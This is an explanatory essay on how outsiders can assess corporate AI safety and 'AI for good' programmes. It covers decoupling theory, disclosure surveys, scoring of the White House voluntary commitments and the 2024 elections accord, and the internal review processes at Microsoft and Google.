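# Corporate AI safety programmes and "AI for good" labs: what they commit to and how outsiders can assess them

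## What these programmes are and what there is to assess

Most large companies that build artificial intelligence also run programmes that aim to make it safe, fair or useful to the public. The companies fund and staff these programmes and decide what to publish about them. Much of what the programmes offer consists of voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no law required the companies to make. Regulators, investors, journalists, job applicants and charities considering a partnership all have reason to ask how far they can rely on these promises, but almost none of them can observe the company's internal work.

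### Four kinds of programme

A responsible-AI team sets a company's internal rules for AI and reviews products against them. It produces standards, review decisions and software for testing models, but outsiders usually see only the standards and some of the software.

Developers of the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, run frontier safety programmes to address severe risks, for instance that a model could help someone build a biological weapon. These programmes mainly publish frontier safety frameworks, which are company policies for identifying and limiting those risks, and system cards, which accompany new models and report their capabilities, tests and safeguards.

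A public-good lab uses company money to apply AI to social, health or environmental problems, usually with nonprofits, universities or governments. These labs, such as Microsoft's, produce tools, datasets and research papers, while corporate foundations with similar aims give grants. The labs are often called "AI for good" labs, so they can be confused with a separate United Nations initiative of the same name, which is the subject of the *AI for Good Impact Report* (2026) from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency.

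An industry partnership is a body that several companies support together, and it produces shared guidance and research. Examples are the Partnership on AI, which also has nonprofit and academic members, and the Frontier Model Forum.

Microsoft and Google each take part in all four. A company with a good flood-mapping lab does not necessarily review its chatbots well, so each programme needs its own assessment.

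### From principles to laws

Many of these programmes began between 2016 and 2018. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft set up the Partnership on AI in 2016. DeepMind opened an ethics research unit the next year, and Google published its AI principles in June 2018, after staff protested against its work on drone imagery for the Pentagon. Public trust in technology companies was falling at the time, partly because of the Cambridge Analytica affair, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) describes how companies responded to this pressure by publishing principles, hiring social scientists and having engineers work on toolkits for measuring fairness.

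After the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, attention shifted to the most capable models and the severe harms they might enable. Seven companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House in July 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks.

Legislatures then turned part of this into law. *Responsible AI in practice* (Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, 2026) covers the main statutes in its legal overview. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024 and has brought it into force in stages. The Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and to report incidents. California passed a law in 2025 that requires large developers to report their risk assessments and safety measures. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect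 in 2026. These laws mostly affect frontier safety programmes and, for products in sensitive fields such as hiring, the work of responsible-AI teams. None of them requires a company to run a public-good lab or join a partnership.

### Decoupling

A company may set up a programme and then make little use of it out of bad faith, but *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) offers another explanation. It argues that organisations adopt many of their offices, policies and professional roles because society regards these as proper, whether or not they help the work. Conforming brings legitimacy, which brings resources and a better chance of survival. One of the paper's examples is safety programmes, which organisations add once safety becomes a recognised public issue with its own professions and laws.

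Rules that win public approval tend to be general, while daily work is specific and urgent, so an organisation that inspected itself closely would mostly document the mismatch. Instead it lets its work diverge from its formal structure, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. It delegates activities to professionals, keeps goals vague, collects little data on results and turns inspection into a ritual. In Meyer and Rowan's example, hospitals define their goal as treating patients rather than curing them. The two researchers also thought outsiders helped to maintain decoupling, since accrediting agencies and boards of trustees often find it easier to accept credentials at face value than to inspect the work. The theory fits best where output is hard to evaluate, as the fairness and safety of AI systems seem to be.

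Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguish two kinds of decoupling. In policy–practice decoupling, the more familiar kind, a policy exists but staff do not follow it. In means–ends decoupling, staff follow the policy, but what they do has little connection with the goal. They argued that means–ends decoupling had become the more common and consequential of the two, as outside pressure for accountability pushed organisations to put their policies into practice. Its distinctive symptoms are increasingly complicated internal structures, endless reform and the diversion of resources from core goals.

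Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former responsible-AI staff at technology companies, and found cases where companies did not put their policies into practice. One interviewee from outside that field, a director they call Siva, worked at a large company with a fairness team and had never consulted it. Siva said that product teams had their own standards and that launches had their own review process. He also said ethical problems rarely surfaced because the company was well managed, but academics had repeatedly and publicly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

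Algorithm audits are a good example of practice without result. Ali and colleagues cite a survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues in which 80% of auditors said they had made recommendations that the audited organisation did not implement. Anyone checking only whether those organisations had audited their systems would still have found that they had. The figure doesn't measure how much advice was rejected, because an auditor with one rejected recommendation out of fifty counts the same as an auditor with fifty. Ali and colleagues found a milder case in their own interviews. When ethics staff introduced engineers to fairness toolkits, the engineers asked what score they had to reach, 80% or 85%, and often nobody could say, so a team can run such a toolkit faithfully without anyone knowing whether the product has become fair.

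These interviews show that decoupling happens in AI companies and give some idea of how, but they don't show how common it is. The researchers contacted more than 150 people, and many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers, so those who talked may well differ from those who declined.

### Ethics washing and the case against the charge

The better-known term, ethics washing, also implies a motive. It means using ethical language or programmes to gain reputation or avoid regulation without changing conduct. Writers differ on which motive matters more. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021) emphasises regulation, arguing that companies talk about ethics to reduce scrutiny and escape burdensome rules. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, emphasises reputation. It describes ethics as appearing in values pages and principles documents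 while release cycles and partnerships shape the real decisions.

Rodrigo Ochigame, who worked in an AI ethics group at MIT's Media Lab that collaborated with the Partnership on AI, later wrote that the talk of "ethical AI" served a Silicon Valley effort to avoid legally enforceable restrictions. This is one participant's interpretation, and it set off a heated argument in the field.

Outsiders can seldom prove a motive, but they are more likely to be able to show a gap between words and conduct. Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025) use this gap to define ethics washing in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*. On their account, publishing high-level principles becomes ethics washing when the principles never turn into regular practice. Publishing them is not ethics washing in itself, although principles lend themselves to it because they are easy to write.

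Some scholars think the charge is made too easily. In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, Bietti (2022) calls the habit of dismissing ethics and moral philosophy as trivial "ethics bashing", and argues that they remain useful for comparing policies. A more practical defence is that an imperfect programme gives people inside the company something to build on. Meyer and Rowan, whom critics of corporate ethics often cite, lend this defence some support. They held that people who display commitment to a formal structure also commit themselves to making things work backstage, and that the good faith this produces "is in no way fraudulent". They took no position on whether decoupled organisations serve society worse overall.

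*Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) reports that practitioners decide how to interpret internal policy when they apply it. A vague principle can therefore become a demanding rule if the reviewer is determined, and presumably a weak one otherwise. Ali and colleagues found that ethics staff cultivated allies on product teams, worked out whose opinion counted there, and presented fairness problems as defects in quality. One of them, Kate, very rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with engineers. This approach sometimes worked, but it depended on personal relationships that a reorganisation could disrupt, and one intern had three different bosses in three months.

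Smith and colleagues found evidence in favour of company AI policies and principles. They surveyed 303 people in product-management roles, across several countries and industries, about what their employers had in place and what they did when using generative AI. After adjusting for firm size and industry, respondents whose employer had a policy on generative AI had 14.4 times the odds of having done adversarial testing and 2.2 times the odds of having audited an AI tool. Respondents whose employer had stated principles also had higher odds of following every practice listed, from 1.8 times for protecting data privacy to 7.1 times for taking responsible-AI training.

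Smith and colleagues overstate the largest of these figures when they say that a policy makes a practice fourteen times more likely. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. If 4% of people without a policy did adversarial testing, an odds ratio of 14.4 would put the share among people with a policy at about 38%, which is roughly nine times as high and still a large difference. The more serious weaknesses are that both halves of the comparison come from the same person's answers, and that a cautious company may write policies and test its models for the same underlying reason, in which case the policy would explain little of the difference.

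### The counterfactual

That doubt concerns the counterfactual, or what would have happened without the programme. A programme's effect is the difference between what happened and the counterfactual, and nobody ever observes the counterfactual.

Ignoring what would have happened without a programme can make it look better than it is. A company might credit its safety review for a delay that an unfinished product would have forced anyway, or credit its lab for a disease-mapping tool that a university was about to build. It can also make a programme look useless. When a reviewer talks a team out of a harmful feature in the first week of design, there is no incident or delay for an outsider to count. Usually the best an assessor can do is find a comparison: a similar company without the programme, the same company before the programme began, or a product that did not go through review. These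 comparisons are imperfect because companies choose whether to have a programme and which products go through it.

### What companies disclose

The broadest study of ordinary corporate practice is by the Thomson Reuters Foundation, the charitable arm of the news and information company, and UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture. It examined 2,972 companies in eleven sectors. Only 355 are information-technology companies, so the study mostly describes businesses that use AI. Its results are a baseline for companies in general rather than for the laboratories that build frontier models.

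| What the company publicly reports | Share of companies |
|---|---|
| An AI strategy or guidelines | 43.7% |
| Oversight of AI by the board or a committee | 40% |
| A team or other resource for AI governance | 31% |
| Any AI impact assessment | 28% |
| Ability to trace ethical impacts to a responsible person or organisation | 15.4% |
| Adherence to an AI governance framework | 13% |
| A policy that a human oversees AI systems | 12.4% |
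| A formal register of its AI models | 2.7% |

An impact assessment is a structured study of the harm a system might do. In the table, 28% of companies report one. The study's most quoted result is that the other 72% report none. Just 7% report an assessment of effects on human rights.

Sources differ on the share of companies that cite a governance framework. The summary of *Responsible AI in practice* gives 13%, while the UN Innovation Network's notice of the study gives one in ten. One page of the study gives 28.7%, which cannot be right, because the same page reports most sectors below 15% and the highest, communication services, at 34.4%. A figure near 13% fits those sector results. Even 13% may overstate voluntary commitment, since 53% of the companies that cite a framework cite the EU AI Act, which many of them have to obey anyway.

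Larger companies are also more likely to report an AI strategy. About 60% of companies worth $50 billion or more do so, compared with 33% of those worth less than $2 billion. Exceeding the average for the whole sample is therefore a low bar for a very large technology company.

Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO chose companies by sector, giving more weight to sectors where AI poses greater risks to workers. Within each sector, they favoured the largest firms. They aimed for a mix of roughly 60% developed and 40% emerging markets, and let investors nominate some companies. They then collected public documents, such as annual reports, responsible-AI webpages and privacy policies, and had a large language model use them to fill in a standard questionnaire for each company. The model could enter an answer only where a document gave explicit evidence. If the evidence was ambiguous, the model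 recorded "insufficient information" and put the ambiguous material in a separate notes field. Analysts spot-checked at least 10% of the sample, and companies could correct or add to their own entries.

So a missing answer has several possible causes. The company may do nothing, or it may carry out impact assessments but keep them private, as many companies do on legal advice. It may describe them in a document that the researchers did not collect, or in wording too loose for the rule. The language model may also have missed the passage. The published percentages combine all these cases. For instance, the 84.6% of companies not counted in the traceability figure include both those that say they cannot trace responsibility and those that do not mention it. In an article on the study, Thomson Reuters wrote that 72% of companies "conduct no AI impact assessments", but that figure does not separate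 companies that conduct none from those whose assessments the study did not find.

The same caution applies to the steady fall in shares down the table, from strategies to registers. Some of the fall is probably decoupling, in which many companies announce intentions and few build the controls. But the shares would fall even if practice were perfect, because companies write strategies to publish them, while a register of models is an internal record that few outsiders have ever asked to see. A company's silence is better treated as a reason to ask it directly. If it has had a fair chance to answer and still produces nothing, its silence becomes some evidence that the control is missing.

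### The chain an assessor follows

Following a single promise through helps show the different points at which a programme can fail. Suppose a company says it tests its AI hiring tools for bias before release.

The assessor first establishes which tools the promise covers, what counts as bias, and whether a new version of an old tool counts as a release. The next step is to check authority, meaning who can hold back a tool that fails and whether that person reports to the executive who wants to sell it. Resources also matter, because a reviewer with full authority but no staff, time or suitable data will approve most tools. Finally, the assessor examines conduct, meaning what the company did with actual releases, especially one that was late or commercially important. Policy–practice decoupling shows up at this stage as a tool released without testing.

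The result is how job applicants fared compared with how they would have fared without the testing. A company can test every tool on schedule and still leave applicants no better off. This is the means–ends kind of failure, and it is much harder to detect from outside. Finally, the assessor needs independent confirmation, because most of the evidence so far will have come from the company itself. Someone the company does not control, such as an academic with access to the tool, a regulator or a court, needs to have examined the same facts.

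## Turning a public promise into claims that can be checked

An assessor has to work out what keeping a promise would involve before asking whether a company kept it. Outsiders can check a commitment if it specifies who must act, what they must do, which products it covers, the deadline, and what evidence would show they did it. A company might promise that from 1 March outside biologists will test every model it sells before release, and that it will publish their findings within 30 days. If a model came out in April and no findings had appeared by June, anyone could tell that the company had broken its promise.

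Real commitments are seldom so definite. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out the best-studied ones, eight commitments that seven companies made in July 2023. They cover red-teaming (adversarial testing), sharing information about risks, securing model weights, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, marking AI-generated audio and images, publishing reports on new models, researching societal risks, and using AI to address society's greatest challenges. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model.

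### What the wording leaves open

In the second commitment, companies promise to "engage closely with governments", civil society and academia "as appropriate". Because each company judges what is appropriate, it can choose which governments to talk to, which models to discuss and when, and what counts as engaging closely. A company that met nobody could say that no meeting had been appropriate, so no evidence could show a breach.

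Other phrases in the July text each weaken one part in particular.

| Part | Wording | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Who | A forum "can facilitate" the sharing of information on risks | The subject is the forum, so this sentence obliges no company to share anything |
| What | Companies "commit generally" to advancing privacy and protecting children | Almost any activity in the area would count |
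| Which products | Models "more powerful than the current industry frontier" | Who compares the models, and whether the frontier moves as new ones come out |
| By when | Marking content from systems introduced "after the watermarking system is developed" | When the company must finish the watermarking system |
| Evidence | Reporting on dangerous capabilities where "responsible to publicly disclose" | How much the company may withhold |

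Some passages are much firmer. Companies must limit access to unreleased weights to "those whose job function requires it", and the red-teaming commitment lists five areas of risk, including a model's capacity to copy itself.

The clause on scope matters most, because the promises about particular models depend on it. In July it covered only models more powerful than those already released, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. If the leading models kept improving, a company behind the leaders could release many models without any of them being covered. When eight more companies signed in September, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) changed the test to models more powerful than the company's own best. This covered more models, but the revision also added exceptions. Companies now had to attend to the listed risks only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and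 any sharing of information had to be consistent with their "contractual obligations". Because companies negotiate their own contracts, they have some control over what the second exception lets them withhold.

The commitments have no fixed end date. The companies "intend" them to last until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" come into force. The EU and California now regulate some of these issues, so a signatory could argue that parts of its promise have lapsed.

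### Thirty questions for sixteen companies

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turns the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each a yes-or-no question based on the commitments' wording. It applies every indicator to all 16 signatories, including Apple, which joined in July 2024, for a total of 480 judgements.

They accepted as evidence only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024, such as blog posts, technical reports and usage policies, and excluded press reports, leaks and outside analyses. They thought this was fairer because each company could control its score by deciding what to publish. They gathered the main documents by hand and found more with a search tool that runs on a language model. When a question concerned a particular system, they judged the company's flagship, which for OpenAI was o1.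 Two researchers scored each item separately, with a source and a quotation, and the whole team settled disagreements.

The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 items, or 75.6%. Two people answering yes or no at random would agree on about half. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording in the commitments. Since two scorers on the same team differed on about a quarter of the items, a company and its critics could differ on as many in good faith.

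OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83%), ahead of Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with four points (13%), though it had signed only about five months before the cut-off. The average score was 53.3% in the full paper's results, 52% in its abstract and 54% in Wang and colleagues' conference version.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score | Companies with full marks |
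|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% | 2 |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% | 2 |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 17% | 0 |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 2 | 34% | 3 |
| Marking AI-generated content | 4 | 92% | 14 |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% | 1 |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% | 1 |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% | 0 |

On the security of model weights, 11 companies scored zero. The paper's detailed results show ten companies at zero and a different average, 23%. The whole difference comes from Palantir, which the researchers gave full marks by default there because they believed it did not develop frontier models.

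Default points also inflate the score for marking AI-generated content. Eight of the companies had no flagship model that made audio or images, and each received all four points for a promise that did not apply to it. The other eight averaged about 84%, still the best result for any commitment. The effect is large for some companies. Half of Palantir's 14 points in the detailed results are defaults, and leaving out the seven inapplicable questions would lower its score from 47% to 30%.

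The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, averaging 74% compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Membership earned points on two indicators about sharing information, but those account for less than 7 of the 34 points between the groups. The members are also among the largest and best-funded AI developers, with more staff to do this work and write about it. The scores don't show how much of this work they would have done without the promise.

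### Reading the zeros and ones

A zero means only that the researchers found no public document good enough to earn the point. As with the missing answers in the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO study, the company may have acted without disclosing it. Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises and still got a zero for internal red-teaming, because it did not show that they covered misuse, societal risks and national security.

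Amazon's zero for external red-teaming is more doubtful. The scorers recorded no relevant evidence, but in a note on another indicator they mentioned that Amazon describes external red-teaming in its technical report without giving results. A few weeks after the cut-off, Schrantz (2025), writing for Amazon to the Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University, described work with other companies on methods for testing its models for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. Amazon might still have failed the researchers' test, which required an account of what the outside testers did, but its zero is poor evidence that no outsiders took part.

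Companies have the best excuse for withholding information about security, where publishing too much could help a thief. Even there, Anthropic disclosed that it had a programme for detecting insider threats, and at least one company met each of the three indicators, so some disclosure is evidently possible. Companies have less excuse for withholding what they promised to publish. The sixth commitment calls for a report on every significant new model within its scope, and the first commits companies to disclosing their red-teaming and safety procedures in these reports, so failing to publish a report on such a model is itself a breach. Only five companies had published safety evaluations that met the researchers' requirements, which included covering severe risks such as biological weapons.

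Full marks need checking as well. A year after the first signing, the AI policy publication *Transformer* examined the same promises in *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*. In that article, the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman found that most companies were technically meeting most commitments, often weakly. He pointed out that OpenAI's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, excluded problems with the company's models. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks for the same scheme. They cite OpenAI's 2023 announcement of it, so a change after Stein-Perlman's review is unlikely to explain the conflict. An assessor would have to read the scheme's rules to resolve the conflict.

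Their bounty scores also depend heavily on how they treated the word "or". Under the White House text, companies agree to set up new bounties or prizes, *or* to add AI systems to a bounty they already run. Wang and colleagues made each option a separate indicator. Google, Meta, Amazon, Adobe and Inflection each did one of the two and scored 50%, although on a plain reading they had kept their promise. Counting either option as enough would raise the average bounty score from 34% to 50%.

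### Two commitments in detail

In the seventh commitment, companies promise research on societal risks, "including on avoiding harmful bias and discrimination, and protecting privacy". They also "commit generally" to various aims, from which Wang and colleagues drew four indicators: whether each company empowers its trust and safety team (the staff who deal with harmful uses of its products), advances AI safety research, advances privacy and protects children.

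A company was judged to "empower" its team if it explicitly mentioned a trust and safety team and its documents showed that the team has the resources or authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection passed. Google's team carries out ethics reviews and impact assessments before launches, and Inflection's can block malicious users and put safeguards in place. OpenAI described a Safety and Security Committee and Microsoft described a responsible-AI council, but neither company passed, so the result depends partly on what companies call their staff. A pass also does not establish that the team can stop a launch.

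The researchers gave credit for any constructive step towards the vaguer aims. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with Thorn and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, two organisations that fight child sexual abuse, though the researchers acknowledge that end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of such abuse. Adobe, by contrast, got no credit for its research on fairness because the indicator requires safety research, even though the commitment's heading plainly covers fairness. Anyone who splits a promise into questions should check that the questions cover the whole promise.

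In the eighth commitment, companies promise to support research and development of AI systems that "can help meet society's greatest challenges", to support education and training for students and workers, and to help citizens understand the technology. A small grant to one cancer-detection project would satisfy the literal wording of the research part. Wang and colleagues applied a stricter standard, requiring the company to contribute more than money and to do so for public benefit rather than commercial gain.

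Nine of the 16 companies met that requirement, eight met the indicator on education, and none met the one on public understanding. OpenAI and Microsoft had launched a $2 million fund for AI literacy, but OpenAI got no credit for it because the fund's description covered what AI can do but not its limitations and impact. Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce had the highest score, 67%. Five companies, including Anthropic, scored zero.

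Even full marks here would not show that anyone had benefited. IBM earned its research point by committing $30 million of technology and services to water management, and would have earned it even if nobody's water supply had improved. Measuring benefit requires a different kind of study. The distinction between public and commercial purposes is also hard to apply consistently. Amazon got no point for serving companies that use AI to develop drugs, because the researchers considered those services commercial, while Palantir got one for a partnership in which a green-energy company uses its software.

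Dates help show whether a promise changed what a company did. Meta's two points under this commitment, for climate research with Carnegie Mellon University and for a deep-learning course, are both based on pages it published in 2022. The work may be valuable, but a promise made in July 2023 did not cause it. The promise is more likely to have influenced Anthropic's bug bounty, which the company extended in 2024, after signing, to cover techniques that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. Even so, Anthropic might have done this anyway.

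### Three recommendations for drafting

Wang and colleagues recommend that commitments be precise about both the goal and the evidence that would show it had been met. They also recommend tailoring commitments to particular companies, or to companies with the same role in the supply chain, so that a firm that builds no models does not promise to protect model weights. As an example, they cite a set of 2024 White House commitments on sexual abuse imagery, which gave Meta and Microsoft different duties because they run different platforms.

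Their last recommendation is that the public should be able to verify commitments. For example, companies could publish a report after six months on what they did for each commitment and whether they would have done it anyway. Anthropic already keeps a public page that matches its commitments to its actions. Such pages help assessors find the relevant actions, but assessors still have to check whether those actions fulfil the commitments. Meta counted its public model documentation as sharing information with other companies and governments, but the researchers rejected this because anyone could already read it.

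A company can choose its own tests and still promise to publish, by a set date, which tests it ran. People usually defend looser wording by saying that it lets companies experiment and lets governments act faster than legislation allows. Several people interviewed by Transformer thought the White House commitments were a good first step for such reasons. These are fair reasons to leave methods open, since nobody yet knows the best way to red-team a model, but they are weaker reasons to leave out dates and evidence.

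### The Munich accord on elections

In February 2024, twenty technology companies announced a joint pledge at the Munich Security Conference to combat deceptive AI content in that year's elections. The signatories, which later numbered 27, ranged from TikTok and OpenAI to the processor designer Arm. The pledge was more definite than the White House commitments because it covered one subject and one year, and it included a promise of transparency to the public. But *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (AI Elections Accord, 2024) is explicitly a voluntary framework, and it calls for "reasonable precautions" and for signals of a file's origin "where appropriate". It set no measures of progress and gave outsiders no right to audit.

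A year later, the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) compared what the signatories had reported with the accord's eight commitments. The signatories had three chances to report. Senator Mark Warner wrote to them in May 2024, and 85% gave him some information. Fewer than half supplied an update for the accord's website that September, and 12 of the 27 answered the Brennan Center's December request. Across all three, companies addressed an average of 66.4% of the commitments. Six companies, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok, responded every time.

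The Brennan Center rated each commitment as met, partly met or not met, and kept each company's best rating from the three occasions (*How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI*, 2025, appendix). The assessors took every claim as true and compared it with the actions listed in the accord. They judged more strictly where the accord used binding language, such as "by sharing best practices", than where it used phrases like "this might include". They marked commitments that could not apply to a company as not applicable, which avoids the default points in the White House study. Arm, for instance, did not need a policy on deceptive content.

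These ratings measure reporting even more directly than the White House scores do. Of the "not met" ratings, 65.5% went to companies that had submitted no report, and the other 34.5% went to companies whose reports did not address the commitment. None was based on evidence that a company failed to act. Google's efforts to educate the public received "partly met" based on a vague sentence on the accord's website, and "met" based on the company's letter to Warner, which described information panels for voters and a €25 million investment in media literacy.

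Assessors could test almost nothing in the vaguest answers. X told Warner that its "safety teams remain alert to any attempt to manipulate the platform", without naming a mechanism or an action. The Brennan Center had asked companies to respond to each numbered commitment, but Schrantz's reply described Amazon's general approach to responsible AI, including its watermarks for images and video, and never mentioned elections. Google's reply to the same request went through the White House commitments one by one. It listed signing the Munich accord as progress on the fifth and signing the 2024 Seoul commitments as progress on the second. An assessor should not give credit for these signings, because making a new promise does not show that a company has kept an earlier one.

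The Brennan Center found no direct evidence that AI-generated disinformation changed the result of any major election in 2024. An assessor can learn little about the accord from this, because no one knows what would have happened without it. For future pledges, the Brennan Center proposes detailed reporting rules and a common fund, financed by the signatories, to pay for independent audits.

The accord's title mentions only the 2024 elections, so it is unclear whether the accord applies to later ones. Verified Voting's *Open Letter re AI Elections* (June 2026) asked technology companies to commit to the accord for future elections and to issue periodic transparency reports.

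## Finding out who can stop a product, and with what resources

A promise to test products before release is only useful if someone can hold back a product that fails. Companies describe many bodies that "oversee", "review" or "support" AI development, but some of these can only give advice, others can demand changes, and a few can refuse a launch. An assessor needs to find out who makes the final decision and who can reverse it. Microsoft is a good case to examine in detail because it describes its internal review at unusual length.

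### Microsoft's standard, office and council

Microsoft's internal rulebook for AI is the Responsible AI Standard. According to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), the company wrote the first version in 2019 and redesigned it over the past year, with help from more than 80 employees on over 30 teams. One chapter now covers AI that Microsoft develops, and another covers other companies' AI applications that Microsoft deploys. Core requirements apply to every model, platform service and application that Microsoft develops. Additional requirements apply to particular cases, such as frontier models, chatbots that people may become emotionally attached to, and agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks using other software.

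The Office of Responsible AI, led by Natasha Crampton, reviews high-impact uses and keeps a list of restricted ones. Above it is the Responsible AI Council, where corporate vice presidents from engineering, sales and other functions meet quarterly for oversight. Brad Smith, the company's president, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer and executive vice president of AI, lead the Council. Within the product groups, division leaders and staff known as responsible-AI champions help teams apply the Standard.

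As the executive who runs AI development, Scott can delay a product with one instruction when told of a safety concern, but also has strong reasons to want products released. The Council meets four times a year, which is too rarely to decide ordinary launches, so most decisions must be made at lower levels. Microsoft does not say whether the Council can overrule the Office, or how a product team could appeal against a reviewer's decision.

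### A product's route through review

A product team first answers a few factual questions about what it is building. Software uses the answers to assign requirements. The team then identifies risks, measures them and adds safeguards, and assessors check the results before release.

Microsoft also requires a Sensitive Uses review if a product's foreseeable use or misuse could affect a person's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. Its examples are a system that prioritises access to health care, a factory safety alarm, and a public camera system that could discourage people from assembling. The Office of Responsible AI works with the product team on these cases. Microsoft's firmest rule is that its staff may not deploy other companies' applications for a restricted use.

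The level of risk also determines who attacks the product in testing. Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), filed under a voluntary scheme run by the OECD, says that an AI Red Team independent of the product groups tests models and products designated as high risk. Developers generally do the manual red-teaming for the rest, and reviewers look at the results before launch. The AI Red Team carried out more than 100 operations in 2025, while the company counted nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI in the year to June 2026. These periods only partly overlap, and one operation may cover several products. Even so, the people who built the products seem to do the manual red-teaming for most of them, although Microsoft also runs automated tests centrally.

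A team that underrates a risk in its answers to the initial questions may avoid the more demanding checks. Microsoft has added quality controls to this step, but it doesn't report how many classifications the controls have corrected.

Microsoft put Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and schedule meetings from a user's work account, through a Sensitive Uses review. The Sensitive Uses team and the AI Red Team identified the main risks, including inaccurate work and malicious instructions hidden in documents or web pages. The developers tested for these risks and added safeguards. Cowork asks before it sends or changes anything, unless the user has already given permission, and it refuses to evaluate individual employees' performance. Microsoft offered it through an early-access programme in March 2026 and released it generally in June.

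An outsider can't tell from this account what the review changed. The developers may have planned the approval step from the start, or the reviewers may have insisted on it. Microsoft also says that testing showed "a higher degree of resistance" to the risks, but doesn't say what it was compared with.

Its account of MAI-Image-1, an image generator, is more informative because it describes a specific change that made the product slightly less useful. Testers found that the model might depict children when a prompt didn't mention them, for example in a picture of people jumping on a trampoline. The team made the filter stricter and accepted that it would block some harmless images. But the team seems to have made this change during its own testing, so it doesn't show that a reviewer can overrule a product manager.

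An older case is better evidence that the Standard has force. In June 2022, Microsoft announced that it would withdraw features of its face-analysis service that were meant to infer people's emotional state, gender and age. The company said it was doing this to make the service comply with the Standard, and existing customers lost features they had been using.

### What the review counts leave out

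Microsoft counted more than 450 Sensitive Uses reviews from July 2025 to June 2026, about nine a week, and nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features, about 48 a week. The Sensitive Uses team has processed more than 1,900 submissions since 2019, so almost a quarter came in that year. More than 30% of the year's sensitive cases involved agents or similar systems, and nearly 30% involved systems built for a particular customer.

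Microsoft does not say how many of these products it refused, delayed or changed. It also describes the same figures sometimes as reviews it conducted and sometimes as cases that teams submitted. These counts could differ, because a team might submit a product and then abandon it before the review is complete.

The missing figures, on how many products reviewers changed, delayed or refused, matter more than the totals. A total mostly measures workload, and it rises whenever a company builds more products or widens the criteria for review, even if reviewers approve everything. Suppose two companies each review 2,500 products, and one approves them all as submitted while the other requires changes to 450, delays 40, refuses ten and approves the rest as submitted. Both can publish the same total, but only the second has evidence that its reviewers affect what it releases.

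The number of refusals is hard to interpret on its own. A low number may mean that reviewers are powerless or that product teams know the rules and drop bad ideas early, while a high number may mean that reviewers are strict or developers are reckless. Figures for changes, delays and withdrawals would help distinguish these cases. So would the number of times an executive overruled a reviewer, which is probably the most revealing figure and the one a company would least like to publish.

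Confidentiality is a weak reason for withholding such totals, since a company can publish them without naming any product. Microsoft already publishes similar figures for problems that people report in its AI products. Its security response centre received more than 11,000 submissions in 2025 and escalated over 600 to full cases. Microsoft also breaks the cases down by type, classing 28% as "not a vulnerability" and 13% as harm derived from AI. It could report the outcomes of its launch reviews in the same way.

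### Google's layers of review

Google reviews its models separately from the products built on them. Its *Progress Report* (2026) says that Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum "approves model releases", which implies that the forum can also withhold approval. Applications go through launch software, central risk reviews by experts, and forums for application launches. A new Chrome feature might therefore need its own review even if it used a model that the Launch Review forum had already approved.

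Google also has an AGI Futures Council, made up of senior managers and board members of Alphabet, its parent company. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. Google says the Council makes recommendations to the board and management about long-term risks and opportunities, but mentions no power to stop a release.

"Approves" is a more definite word than any Microsoft uses for its Council. But in its account of the forum, Google doesn't name the members, explain how they decide or say who can reverse a decision. Membership matters because approval by managers responsible for shipping the model means less than approval by people with no stake in the launch. As at Microsoft, the published numbers mostly measure activity. One of Google's red teams completed more than 350 exercises in 2025, but Google doesn't say how many delayed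 or changed a launch.

Google has explained at least one important approval in a separate report, which describes how it tested Gemini 3 for severe risks and why it judged the model safe to release. Unlike a total, this reasoning gives outsiders something to dispute.

### What staff say about their authority

Interviews with responsible-AI staff help show how far these procedures work in practice. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021) drew on 26 interviews with people doing this work in industry. The interviewees most often had to deal with a lack of accountability and with decision-makers who acted only under outside pressure. The researchers then discussed their early findings in a workshop at a machine-learning conference, and one recommendation from it was to let people at several levels of a company veto a product.

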